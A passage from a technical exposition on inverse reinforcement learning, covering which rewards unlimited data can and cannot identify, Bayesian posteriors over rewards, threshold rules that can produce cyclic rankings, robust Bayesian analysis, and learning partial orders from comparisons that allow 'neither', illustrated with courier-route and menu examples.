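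Intersecting reward sets can also create a false tie. If one diner takes the muffin and another takes the cake, and the learner treats both choices as optimal under one shared reward, only rewards that score muffin and cake equally remain. The order then ranks the two as equal, though possibly neither diner values them equally.

Some pairs are unranked in a feasible set because the demonstrations did not test them. The diner who took the muffin may firmly prefer cake to soup or, like courier I, may not rank them at all, and the learner computes the same set in both cases. Taking the muffin off the menu would test the pair, but choosing cake or soup would not prove that the diner ranks them.

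## What unlimited data still leave undetermined about a reward

Watching the diner take the muffin another thousand times would not show how the diner ranks cake and soup. The kind of data determines which questions stay open even when the data are unlimited.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes a data source as a function f. For any reward R, f(R) is what unlimited data from that source would show if R were the person's reward. For demonstrations, f(R) is the person's policy, and for comparisons, it is how often the person picks each trajectory out of each pair. If the person's actual reward is R*, the learner observes f(R*), and every reward R with f(R) = f(R*) fits the data perfectly. The function therefore sorts all rewards into classes, and unlimited data identify only the class that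 contains R*.

If the learner only needs an optimal policy, it can use any reward in the class that the data cannot distinguish, as long as all rewards in that class have the same optimal policies. Combining two data sources also leaves less ambiguity than using either alone if each separates some rewards that the other cannot.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Four kinds of change to a reward matter here. Rewards may now depend on the next state s′ as well as the state s and action a.

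- Potential shaping: R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) − ψ(s), where the potential ψ can be any function of the state.
- Positive scaling: R′ = cR, with c > 0.
- Constant shift: R′ = R + c.
- Redistribution: any change that preserves each action's expected reward, averaged over the possible next states.

The formula for feasible rewards already includes potential shaping, with ψ = −V. Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case in which ψ equals −c/(1 − γ) everywhere, but only if trajectories never end. If they can end, the potential has to be zero in the final state, and a constant bonus for every step gives the person a reason to keep going.

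Suppose the person behaves optimally and takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Unlimited demonstrations then reveal only which actions are optimal. The rewards that fit the data are those the feasible-reward formula produces with strictly positive penalties on the actions the person never takes, along with all redistributions of these rewards. Constant rewards usually don't fit, because under a constant reward every action is optimal, so the person would take them all. If the person may ignore some optimal actions, constant rewards fit too, and the data may not even determine which policies are optimal.

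Demonstrators who make mistakes can reveal more. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. For any two actions a and b, a Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities satisfy

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)} = \beta\,\bigl[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)\bigr].$$

A learner that knows β can therefore calculate how much worse each action is than the best one. In the earlier example with two junctions, four rewards all made it optimal to move from junction 1 and stay at junction 2. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational courier would move from junction 1 50%, 62%, 73% and 73% of the time under those four rewards, respectively, and stay at junction 2 50%, 82%, 73% and 50% of the time. Each reward gives a different pair of percentages, so the learner can tell all four apart.

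What stays open is one number per state. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so a policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that the n missing numbers are the values of the states. Their demonstrator is slightly different and maximises return plus λ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are. The rewards that fit such a policy π are exactly those of the form

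$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where v can be any function of the state. Economists got there earlier. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar proved the equivalent result in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice, the economists' counterpart of IRL.

Comparisons between trajectories follow the same pattern. If the person's errors follow the Boltzmann model, their exact frequency gives the exact difference in return, whereas comparisons without errors reveal only the order. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 10 under one reward, and 0, 9 and 10 under another. Error-free comparisons are the same under both rewards. But a policy that leads to the best or the worst trajectory with equal probability has an expected return of 5, which is higher than the middle trajectory's return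 under the first reward and lower under the second. Errors therefore add information, but only if they have exactly the form that the learner assumes.

### One order described many ways, or several orders

A class can contain infinitely many rewards that all rank policies the same way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when shaping, positive scaling and redistribution can turn one into the other. Any other difference between two rewards changes how at least two policies compare.

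The table combines this theorem with the results of Skalse and colleagues. It ignores rewards for transitions that can never occur.

| Unlimited data | Changes the data cannot detect | Do the data fix the ranking of policies? |
|---|---|---|
| All optimal actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Usually not |
| Boltzmann-rational policy, β known | Shaping, redistribution | Yes |
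| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | None | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the same shaping, and positive scaling | Not always, if outcomes depend on chance |
| Error-free comparisons of lotteries over trajectories | The same shaping, and positive scaling | Yes |

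The number of rewards in the set does not determine how much of the unanimity order is missing. A learner that watches a Boltzmann-rational person ends up with infinitely many rewards, but its order has no gaps. A learner that watches an optimal person usually has gaps in its order, because the rewards in its class give different rankings of the policies that the person never chose.

Neither kind of ambiguity is incomplete preference, because every reward in a class gives every policy an expected return and therefore ranks every pair of policies. A gap in the unanimity order means that some of these complete rankings disagree and the learner does not know which one is the person's. This reading depends on the framework's initial assumption that the person has a single reward R*. If the person is courier I, who has two rewards and no exchange rate between them, the same calculation still returns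 a class of complete rankings, with no sign that the assumption was false.

### When harmless differences start to matter

Two rewards that describe the same order in one environment may describe different orders in another. Suppose the learner observes a person whose discount factor is 0.5, and a program later plans with the learned reward at 0.9. Shaping with potential ψ at the old factor then adds the following to the return:

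$$-\psi(s_0) + \sum_{t\ge 1} 0.9^{\,t-1}\,(0.5-0.9)\,\psi(s_t).$$

At a discount factor of 0.5, every term after the first would be zero. At 0.9, each later visit to a state s earns −0.4ψ(s), discounted. Because the data put no limit on ψ, nothing in them rules out a reward that makes an irrelevant street corner extremely attractive.

Redistribution causes a similar problem. If a road is equally likely to be clear or jammed, a reward of 10 points for clear and −10 for jammed averages zero, so it fits the same behaviour as no reward for either. In a city where the road is clear 60% of the time, the same rewards average 2 points, and rewards a thousand times larger would average 2,000.

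Skalse and Abate measured such effects with a distance between rewards that is at most 1 and is zero when two rewards rank all policies identically. They proved that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, the distance between rewards in the same class can reach 1. Changing the discount factor has the same effect in any environment where actions matter. These worst-case results show that the data cannot exclude a badly wrong reward, but a learner with a sensible bias towards simple rewards may never pick one. Redistribution also disappears if the learner assumes that rewards do not depend on the next state.

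The learner can also be wrong about how the person's behaviour relates to the reward. Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model robust to an error if every reward the learner might infer is still equivalent to the person's own. If equivalent rewards must rank all policies identically, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong β, which rescales the reward. If they need only have the same optimal policies, the model is also robust to any demonstrator who tries every action and takes the best ones most often. The model of perfect optimality is not robust to any error. None of these models is robust to wrong transition probabilities or, except in trivial environments, to a wrong discount factor.

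People don't seem to discount by a constant factor, which is a problem for methods that assume they do. Psychologists often find that hyperbolic discounting fits better, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt) on a reward t steps away. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefits give 30 the step after that. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0.

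In this model, someone who pays for a gym and doesn't use it still ranks exercise and rest completely at every moment, but the ranking changes as the exercise gets closer. A "naïve" person buys the membership and then goes home. A "sophisticated" one foresees this and never buys it, while a "resolute" one sticks to the plan and exercises.

Even a learner that models all this correctly may be unable to work out what the person would do without the bias. In almost any environment where every run ends within a fixed number of steps, each reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under ordinary discounting with factor γ. The exception is when the person discounts a reward delayed by one step by a factor of exactly γ.

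### Watching the same reward in several environments

Shaping is dangerous when the environment changes, but demonstrations from different environments can help to remove it. If two demonstrators share a reward R(s, a) but face different transition probabilities or discount factors, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives two expressions for R, one from each policy. With n states and k actions, setting these expressions equal for every state and action gives nk linear equations in 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues proved that if the environments differ enough, either the equations determine the reward up to a constant shift, or no single reward fits both policies.

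Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ enough" into a condition that a program can check. Write T for the matrix of transition probabilities under a given action. Then the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1.$$

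The missing 1 accounts for the constant, which no amount of this data can determine.

For the courier with two junctions, changing the discount factor alone is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Let D₁ be the difference in value between the junctions at discount factor γ₁, and D₂ the difference at γ₂. The frequencies of staying and moving at the two discount factors give D₁ − D₂ and γ₁D₁ − γ₂D₂. If γ₁ ≠ γ₂, these two quantities determine D₁ and D₂, and therefore the reward up to a constant.

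Rolland and colleagues checked the condition on 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and it held every time. It also held on a 100-square grid where the experts' moves went off course to different degrees, and on the same grid when only the discount factor differed.

Identifying the reward always fails if part of the state evolves on its own, like the weather. A bonus for sunny days raises every policy's return equally, so no number of experts can reveal it, and it doesn't change which policy is optimal. On a grid with wind, Rolland and colleagues never identified the reward, but after watching four experts under different winds, they could compute an optimal policy for any other wind distribution.

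Additional assumptions can take the place of additional environments. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552, below the 799 required for identification. Rolland and colleagues could identify the reward exactly after assuming that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, existing capital and new investment). Another option, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes to van der Laan and colleagues, is to assume that some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state, which determines even the constant.

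### Why one environment can hide several rewards

All these results assume one reward. Suppose instead that a person has several, R₁ to R_m, and no weights for trading them off. This person can still compare policies by the Pareto rule, and a policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy beats it under that rule. In a single environment, a person who follows a Pareto-optimal policy behaves exactly like someone with one reward.

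1. As before, the achievable occupancy measures d form a polytope, and the return under each reward, Rᵢ·d, is linear in d.
2. The achievable lists of returns (R₁·d, …, R_m·d) therefore form a polytope too. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, proved that deterministic policies achieve all its corners.
3. Take the tangent cone to this second polytope at the point that the person's policy achieves. Because the policy is Pareto-optimal, no direction in the cone raises one return without lowering another.
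4. The cone therefore has no point in common with the set of non-negative vectors whose entries sum to 1. Both sets are convex and closed, and the second is bounded, so a plane strictly separates them. This gives weights w such that w·y ≤ 0 for every direction y in the cone and w·z > 0 for every z in the other set. That set includes the vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so every weight is positive.
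5. No achievable policy, then, has a higher return than the person's under the single reward w₁R₁ + … + w_mR_m.

The argument proves that a positive mixture of the person's own rewards fits, which is a stronger result than showing that constant rewards fit. If we know the courier cares about speed and safety, and restrict the learner to rewards that increase with both, it will still find one that explains everything courier I does.

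The argument holds only if policies can randomise. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) credits the result for such policies to Lu and colleagues (2022) and shows that it can fail for deterministic ones. Suppose the only options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None of them beats another on both scores. But with positive weights that sum to 1, (4, 4) always has a weighted score of 4 and one of the other two always has at least 5, so no such weights make (4, 4) the best. If the person can toss a fair coin to choose between the other two, the average is (5, 5), which is higher than (4, 4) on both scores, so (4, 4) is no longer Pareto-optimal.

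The person must also follow a Pareto-optimal policy overall. Suppose a city has routes A = (8, 2), B = (2, 8) and C = (7, 7), and courier I takes A on some days and B on others. A and B are each Pareto-optimal, but splitting days equally between them averages (5, 5), which is worse than C on both scores. A is optimal only if the weight on speed is at least 5/6, and B only if it is at most 1/6, so the choices in this one city are enough to rule out a fixed weight.

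### Two cities without a common weight

With more than one environment, a conflict can appear even if the person behaves consistently in each. Suppose that in one city, which has only routes A and B, the courier always takes A. If w is the weight on speed, this requires

$$8w + 2(1-w) \;\ge\; 2w + 8(1-w), \quad\text{so}\quad w \ge \tfrac12.$$

In a second city, the courier always takes a route that scores (4, 5) over one that scores (9, 1). This requires

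$$4w + 5(1-w) \;\ge\; 9w + (1-w), \quad\text{so}\quad w \le \tfrac49.$$

No weight satisfies both. Courier I, with weights 0.2 and 0.8, could easily make these choices, because its two weights rank each pair in opposite orders and so leave both pairs unranked.

The two conflicting inequalities rule out a courier who has one fixed weight and always chooses optimally, but they don't show which part of that description is wrong. The courier may make small mistakes. With w = 10/21, each choice gives up only about 0.29 points, and a Boltzmann-rational courier with β = 1 makes a mistake of that size 43% of the time. If the courier repeats both choices dozens of times without exception, independent mistakes become a poor explanation. The courier may also have grown more cautious between the two cities, or something other than speed and safety may matter in the second city, such as a steep hill on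 the faster route. Or the courier may have no exchange rate between speed and safety at all.

The absence of a conflict doesn't prove much either. Even if Courier I took the faster route everywhere out of habit, a single high weight on speed would explain every choice.

To detect such conflicts in general, the learner has to exclude trivial rewards, under which all policies have the same expected return. Let the weights on speed and safety be any non-negative numbers a and b, rather than w and 1 − w. The first city then requires a ≥ b and the second requires 4b ≥ 5a. Only a = b = 0 satisfies both. The intersection of the two feasible sets therefore contains the zero reward, so a program that only checks whether the intersection is empty will miss the conflict. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 excludes the zero reward. In larger problems, the learner has to remove every trivial reward and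 fix the scale of the rest, because any tolerance for small losses also admits nearly constant rewards.

Trivial rewards don't cause this problem with the noisy demonstrators of Cao and colleagues, who would choose every action equally often if all policies were equally good. A single environment still can't produce a conflict, because their formula yields a reward for any policy that gives every action some probability, but two environments can. On the grid of Rolland and colleagues, with 100 squares and four actions, there are 400 equations of rank 199, so a common reward exists only if the two policies satisfy 201 further conditions. A person with several rewards will probably violate some of these conditions, but so will a person with one reward who is more careful in one environment than in the other.

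## Turning a Bayesian posterior over rewards into a set or a partial order

A feasible set divides rewards into those that fit the behaviour and those that don't. Bayesian IRL instead gives each reward a probability, so a reward that explains the behaviour badly becomes unlikely but remains possible. Turning this posterior into a set or a partial order requires a further rule, and the choice of rule affects which pairs stay unranked.

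### From a prior to a posterior

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) start with a prior P(R), which gives the probability of each reward before the learner has seen any behaviour. They suggest a uniform prior when the learner has no other information, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably have rewards near zero. For planning problems with a few valuable goals, they suggest a Beta prior, which has peaks at both ends of the scale.

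The second ingredient is the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions D under a given reward. It uses the Boltzmann model, also known as softmax, in every state:

$$P(D\mid R)=\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,b)}}.$$

Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the probability of each reward after seeing the behaviour:

$$P(R\mid D)\;\propto\;P(D\mid R)\,P(R).$$

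This formula leaves out a constant that is hard to compute, and there are infinitely many rewards to evaluate. Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling avoids both problems. The program starts at some reward and proposes a small random change. If the new reward has a higher posterior density, the program moves there. If not, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old one. The unknown constant cancels in this ratio. In the long run, the program visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability, so the rewards it visits serve as a sample from the posterior.

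Each step needs the optimal values Q* for the proposed reward, which means solving a planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, saves work by keeping the current optimal policy and adjusting it only when the new reward makes another policy better. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the calculation. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes the values Q* and derives the reward from them, which takes one subtraction per state and action:

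$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

On a grid with 144 states, PolicyWalk took 246 seconds to produce the equivalent of one independent sample, and ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds.

Larger problems still require approximations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) fits a Gaussian distribution to the optimal values instead of sampling them. Its method, QVIRL, is the first in Bayesian IRL to learn from raw pixels, which it did on the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders. On 100 random grids with known rewards, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states. Those of an earlier approximation, AVRIL, contained it in only 52%, because AVRIL uses a single estimate of the optimal values and ignores the uncertainty about them. An order based on AVRIL's intervals would therefore rank many pairs on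 much weaker evidence than they would need for 90% confidence.

The posterior does not leave any pairs unranked by itself. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward, and this average is again a single reward that ranks everything. Choosing the most probable reward has the same effect. (They also showed that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's heuristic picks the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, so it contains a hidden prior.)

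### Three rules for ranking a pair

Write G_R(x) for the expected return of option x under reward R. At least three rules turn a posterior into an order with gaps.

- Unanimity over the support: x ≽ y if G_R(x) ≥ G_R(y) for every R in the support of P(R | D).
- Unanimity over a credible set: x ≽ y if G_R(x) ≥ G_R(y) for every R in C, where C is a set with P(C | D) ≥ 1 − δ.
- Pairwise threshold: x ≻ y if P(G_R(x) > G_R(y) | D) ≥ t.

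The first two rules always give a preorder, as long as the learner uses one fixed set of rewards for all the comparisons. The relation is reflexive because every option does at least as well as itself under every reward. It is transitive because if every reward in the set puts x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then they all put x at least as high as z.

The support is the smallest closed set of rewards with a total probability of 1. Under the softmax likelihood, a Boltzmann-rational person has some chance of taking any action, however bad, so no finite amount of behaviour rules out any reward. The posterior therefore has the same support as the prior, and the first rule gives the same order however much behaviour the learner sees. If the courier's weight on speed can be anything from 0 to 1, this is the Pareto order, which leaves A and B unranked even after ten thousand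 trips along route A.

A credible set depends on the data because it leaves out improbable rewards. Many sets contain 95% of the posterior probability, and they can give different orders. The usual choice is the set with the highest density. If that set includes a small region around a constant reward, the resulting order ranks no two policies with different occupancy measures, for the same reason that small tolerances left the order of Kim and colleagues empty. Fixing the scale of the rewards helps. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017), which uses posterior samples to bound how much a policy might lose, makes the absolute values of the reward weights sum to 1.

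The second rule also becomes very cautious when there are many unknown rewards. Suppose the posterior is roughly normal. With one unknown reward, the 95% highest-density set ranks x above y when the mean difference in return is at least 2 posterior standard deviations. With 100 unknown rewards, the difference has to be at least 11 standard deviations, because a region that contains 95% of a 100-dimensional distribution extends far in every direction, and x must have a higher return than y everywhere in it. The pairwise rule with t = 0.95 requires 1.6 standard deviations in both cases.

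If every reward in a 95% credible set puts x strictly above y, the pairwise rule at 95% also ranks x above y. The reverse can fail, because the rewards that rank x above y and those that rank y above z may form different sets, each with 95% of the probability. Combining such rankings can produce a cycle.

| Reward | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | X | Y | Z |
| R₂ | Y | Z | X |
| R₃ | Z | X | Y |

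A probability threshold can produce a cyclic ranking, as in the voting paradox, with rewards in place of voters. Suppose the posterior gives R₁, R₂ and R₃ a probability of 1/3 each. X beats Y under R₁ and R₃, Y beats Z under R₁ and R₂, and Z beats X under R₂ and R₃. Each of these rankings has a probability of 2/3, so a threshold of 60% puts X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, which is not a partial order.

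Usiskin (1964), in *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox*, showed that the least probable link in a cycle of n options can have a probability of at most (n − 1)/n. If every link had a higher probability, each would fail with a probability below 1/n, so the chance that at least one failed would be below 1. Some reward would then satisfy every link and rank an option above itself, which is impossible. Rotating a list of n options, as in the table, reaches this limit. A 95% threshold can therefore produce a cycle among 20 options, and a 99% threshold can produce one among 100. A city with ten junctions and two streets out of each has 1,024 deterministic policies, so the threshold must be above 99.9% to rule out every possible cycle among them.

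Usiskin also found that the limit is lower if the options' values are statistically independent, at about 62% for three options and approaching 75% as the number of options grows. This lower limit doesn't apply to two routes that share a street or a reward weight, because their returns aren't independent.

Even without cycles, the third rule may not give a preorder. Suppose the order X, Y, Z has a probability of 90%, and the orders Y, Z, X and Z, X, Y have 5% each. At a threshold of 95%, X ranks above Y and Y ranks above Z, but X does not rank above Z, because that has a probability of only 90%. *Label Ranking with Partial Abstention based on Thresholded Probabilistic Models* (Cheng, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) describes a repair that first finds the lowest threshold without cycles and then adds every ranking that transitivity requires. At the 95% threshold here, the second step would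 put X above Z, even though the probability of that ranking is below the threshold.

Cheng and colleagues also proved that some models never need this repair, including the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model applied to a choice between two options. However, their result concerns how often a person with known utilities chooses x over y, while the third rule uses the probability that x is better. If the learner knows that A's utility exceeds B's by 0.1, the person chooses A 52% of the time, but the probability that A is better is 100%. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking* that a threshold on choice probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model amounts to a minimum gap in utility. Pairs with a smaller gap stay unranked however much the learner knows.

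In practice the learner has a finite sample of rewards from the posterior. Ranking a pair whenever all the samples agree gives a preorder, but the sample size then implicitly sets the confidence level, so running the program for longer can remove rankings. If 0.1% of the posterior probability disagrees with a ranking, 100 independent samples will all support it 90% of the time, but 5,000 samples will all support it less than 1% of the time.

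States also have to be compared within each sampled reward function. In one ValueWalk experiment, an expert on a small grid heads for a corner where the run ends. The corner may have a positive reward, or it may have a mildly negative one and be the quickest way to escape states with worse rewards. It had a negative reward only in samples where other states did too. The reward ranges of two states, each computed separately, can therefore overlap even if almost every sample ranks the states the same way.

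### How the gaps depend on the level, the prior and the data

Suppose again that the courier's weight on speed, w, can be anything from 0 to 1. Route A's return exceeds B's by 12w − 6, so A is better if w is above 1/2. The learner assumes β = 1 and sees the courier choose A every time. One prior is uniform. The other is for a learner who expects a careful courier, and it puts 90% of the probability on weights below 1/2 and 10% on weights above, spread evenly within each half. The table shows the posterior probability that A ranks above B.

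| Choices of A observed | Uniform prior | Careful-courier prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 88.5% | 46.1% |
| 2 | 96.1% | 73.5% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 87.9% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 94.6% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

After three choices, a learner with the uniform prior ranks the pair at the 95% level but not at the 99% level. A learner with the other prior ranks the pair at neither level. Two more choices are enough to rank the pair at the 95% level under both priors. With the uniform prior, the highest-density credible set gives the same answers as the pairwise rule, because the set consists of all weights above some cut-off.

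The courier is the same in both columns and at both the 95% and 99% levels. Whether A and B are incomparable for the courier therefore doesn't depend on the level the learner chooses. If a gap in the order appears or disappears when the learner's settings change, it reflects the learner's uncertainty.

The prior also matters outside toy examples. When Ramachandran and Amir learned the rewards of simulated adventure games, a prior under which similar states tend to have related rewards gave much smaller errors than a uniform or Gaussian prior. Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior and left the effect of other priors to future work.

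### How forced choices turn a gap into a tie

In a forced choice, the person must pick one option and cannot answer "equal" or "cannot compare". Suppose the learner asks a person to choose between A and B n times, and the person picks each one half the time. Let d be the difference in utility between A and B, measured so that β = 1. The Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A is σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), and the log-likelihood of the answers is

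$$\ell(d)=\tfrac n2\log\sigma(d)+\tfrac n2\log\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr).$$

Its slope is n/2 − nσ(d), which is zero at d = 0. Its second derivative there is −nσ(0)(1 − σ(0)) = −n/4. With a prior that is fairly flat around zero, the posterior is therefore close to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n/4}}=\frac{2}{\sqrt n}.$$

That is 0.2 after 100 answers and 0.02 after 10,000. By then the posterior puts 95% probability on d being within about 0.04 of zero, where the person would choose A between 49% and 51% of the time.

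This conclusion is correct if the person is indifferent. But courier I, who does not rank the two routes, may also choose each one half the time when forced to choose. The learner then wrongly becomes just as confident of a tie, and more questions of the same kind increase that confidence.

This mistake may not be visible in the order itself. With exactly half the answers on each side, the probability that A is better stays at 50%, so the pairwise rule leaves A and B unranked for any n. The mistake appears when the learner compares B with A+, which is half a point better than A under every weight. The difference between A+ and B has a posterior mean of 0.5 and the same standard deviation as before, so after 100 answers A+ ranks above B with a probability of 99.4%. After asking only about A and B, the learner has concluded that a small improvement is enough to decide between them, which is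 false for courier I.

Real answers rarely split exactly in half. If each answer is an independent fair coin toss, the pairwise rule at 95% will rank A and B in one direction or the other about 10% of the time, whatever the number of answers. A learner that checks after every answer and stops when it reaches the threshold will eventually rank them, in a direction determined by chance. If courier I habitually picks A 70% of the time when pressed, the posterior settles around d = 0.85, a firm preference for A.

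These errors all arise because every hypothesis in the model ranks every pair. Bayes' theorem only redistributes probability among hypotheses in the prior, so it cannot give any to a hypothesis that leaves a pair unranked. The pairwise rule and the credible set leave a pair unranked only when the complete rankings they summarise disagree about it.

Adding more rewards doesn't necessarily let a learner discover incomparability. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, let the data determine how many rewards a group of experts has, but they still model each demonstration as coming from one complete reward. To discover incomparability, a learner needs a prior that includes partial orders, and such priors exist.

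### Several priors at once

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a better reason to read the set as more than temporary ignorance. They observe that someone who puts a vase in the centre of a table may want it in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup. They write that there is "never one 'true' reward function" behind a demonstration, but a set. If the evidence leaves several rewards open and the learner has no good reason to prefer one prior over another, a single posterior is more precise than the learner's knowledge. The robot in the paper still asks for more demonstrations until its risk of a large loss is low enough, which makes sense only if there is something left to learn.

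Robust Bayesian analysis works with many priors and reports what holds under all of them. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, developed a version for problems that are only partially identifiable. Write φ for whatever unlimited data would reveal, such as the person's policy, and I(φ) for the set of rewards that fit it. Any prior then splits into two factors:

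$$P(R)=P(\phi)\,P(R\mid\phi).$$

Data can change the first factor but never the second. Suppose a diner always chooses the muffin over cake and soup, and a learner assumes the diner always picks the best option. Given that the muffin is best, one prior may put a 50% chance on the diner preferring cake to soup, and another may put 90%. After the diner chooses the muffin a thousand more times, the two posteriors still give 50% and 90%.

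According to *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016), the data in general locate a region, and the prior determines the probabilities within it even with unlimited data. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) reports that in some macroeconomic applications, much of the apparent information in the posterior came from the part of the prior that data cannot revise.

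Giacomini and Kitagawa therefore keep one prior for φ and allow every possible P(R | φ). This gives a set of posteriors. The lowest probability that any of them gives to a ranking is

$$\underline P(x\succsim y\mid D)=P\bigl(G_R(x)\ge G_R(y)\text{ for every }R\in I(\phi)\;\big|\;D\bigr).$$

This is because if even one reward in I(φ) disagrees with the ranking, some prior puts all its weight on that reward. As the data determine φ more precisely, this lowest probability normally approaches 1 if all the rewards in I(φ) agree with the ranking by a clear margin, and 0 if any of them clearly disagrees. So with enough data, robust Bayesian analysis recovers the unanimity order of the feasible set, apart from borderline cases. It leaves cake and soup unranked, as it should on this evidence.

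A threshold on these lowest probabilities can still produce cycles. A safer method starts from a credible set for φ. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) does this for the economists' counterpart of IRL. It finds a credible set of choice probabilities, then collects every parameter value that fits at least one of them. Unanimity over the resulting set of rewards is a preorder that does not depend on the part of the prior that data cannot revise.

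(In IRL, "robust" can also mean something else. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a single prior about how accurately the expert understands the environment, and return one best estimate.)

A gap that remains after unlimited data of one kind looks more like a feature of the person than one that closes after two more choices, but a different kind of data could still close it. If the muffin is off the menu, for example, the choice between cake and soup becomes part of φ. The width of the set also depends on which priors the learner admits. Admitting all of them may leave very few rankings in the order, while admitting only reasonable ones requires someone to decide which are reasonable.

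Using several priors does not prevent the false tie either. A person's forced choices between A and B reveal d directly, so d belongs to φ and has the same distribution in every posterior in Giacomini and Kitagawa's set. Using several priors for φ as well would make little difference after 10,000 evenly split answers, because any prior that is smooth and positive around zero leads to nearly the same posterior. For courier I, each of these posteriors would assign a probability of almost 1 to A and B being tied.

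## Learning a partial order from comparisons that allow "cannot compare"

Courier I ended up with a false tie between A and B because every question forced a choice. A natural remedy is to allow a third answer. *Sorting and Selection in Posets* (Daskalakis, Karp and colleagues, 2007) studies a respondent who never makes mistakes and answers every question about two items with "the first", "the second" or "neither". The learner must recover the whole partial order with as few questions as possible.

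### Which questions a learner can skip

Suppose we add a fourth route, A− = (7.5, 1.5), to A+, A and B. It is half a point worse than A on both speed and safety. Courier I ranks A+ above A and A above A−, and does not rank B against any of them. Four questions are enough to learn this order, even though there are six pairs.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| A+ or A? | A+ |
| A or A−? | A |
| A+ or B? | Neither |
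| A− or B? | Neither |

The first two answers put A+ above A− by transitivity. A and B must be unranked too, because if B were above A, it would also be above A−, and if B were below A, it would also be below A+. Either would contradict one of the last two answers, which were "neither".

The learner has to ask all four of these questions. Heitzig (2018), in *The asymptotic complexity of partial sorting*, proved that a learner has to ask about a pair directly whenever changing only that pair's relation would leave a valid partial order. This applies to two ranked items with nothing between them, and to two unranked items if ranking them would not force any other ranking. For example, B could be just below A+ without any other pair changing, so answers about other pairs cannot rule this out.

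Some orders can be learned only by comparing every pair. One example replaces A− with C = (7, 7), which courier I ranks above A and B but cannot compare with A+. All six pairs then meet Heitzig's condition.

A learner does not know the order in advance, so it usually asks some questions that turn out to be unnecessary. Heitzig found the best strategy for four items by computer search. It takes 5.461 questions on average over the 219 possible partial orders. For five items, the average is 8.744 questions out of 10. As the number of items n grows, the average approaches n²/4, or about half of all pairs.

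### Why the cost depends on width

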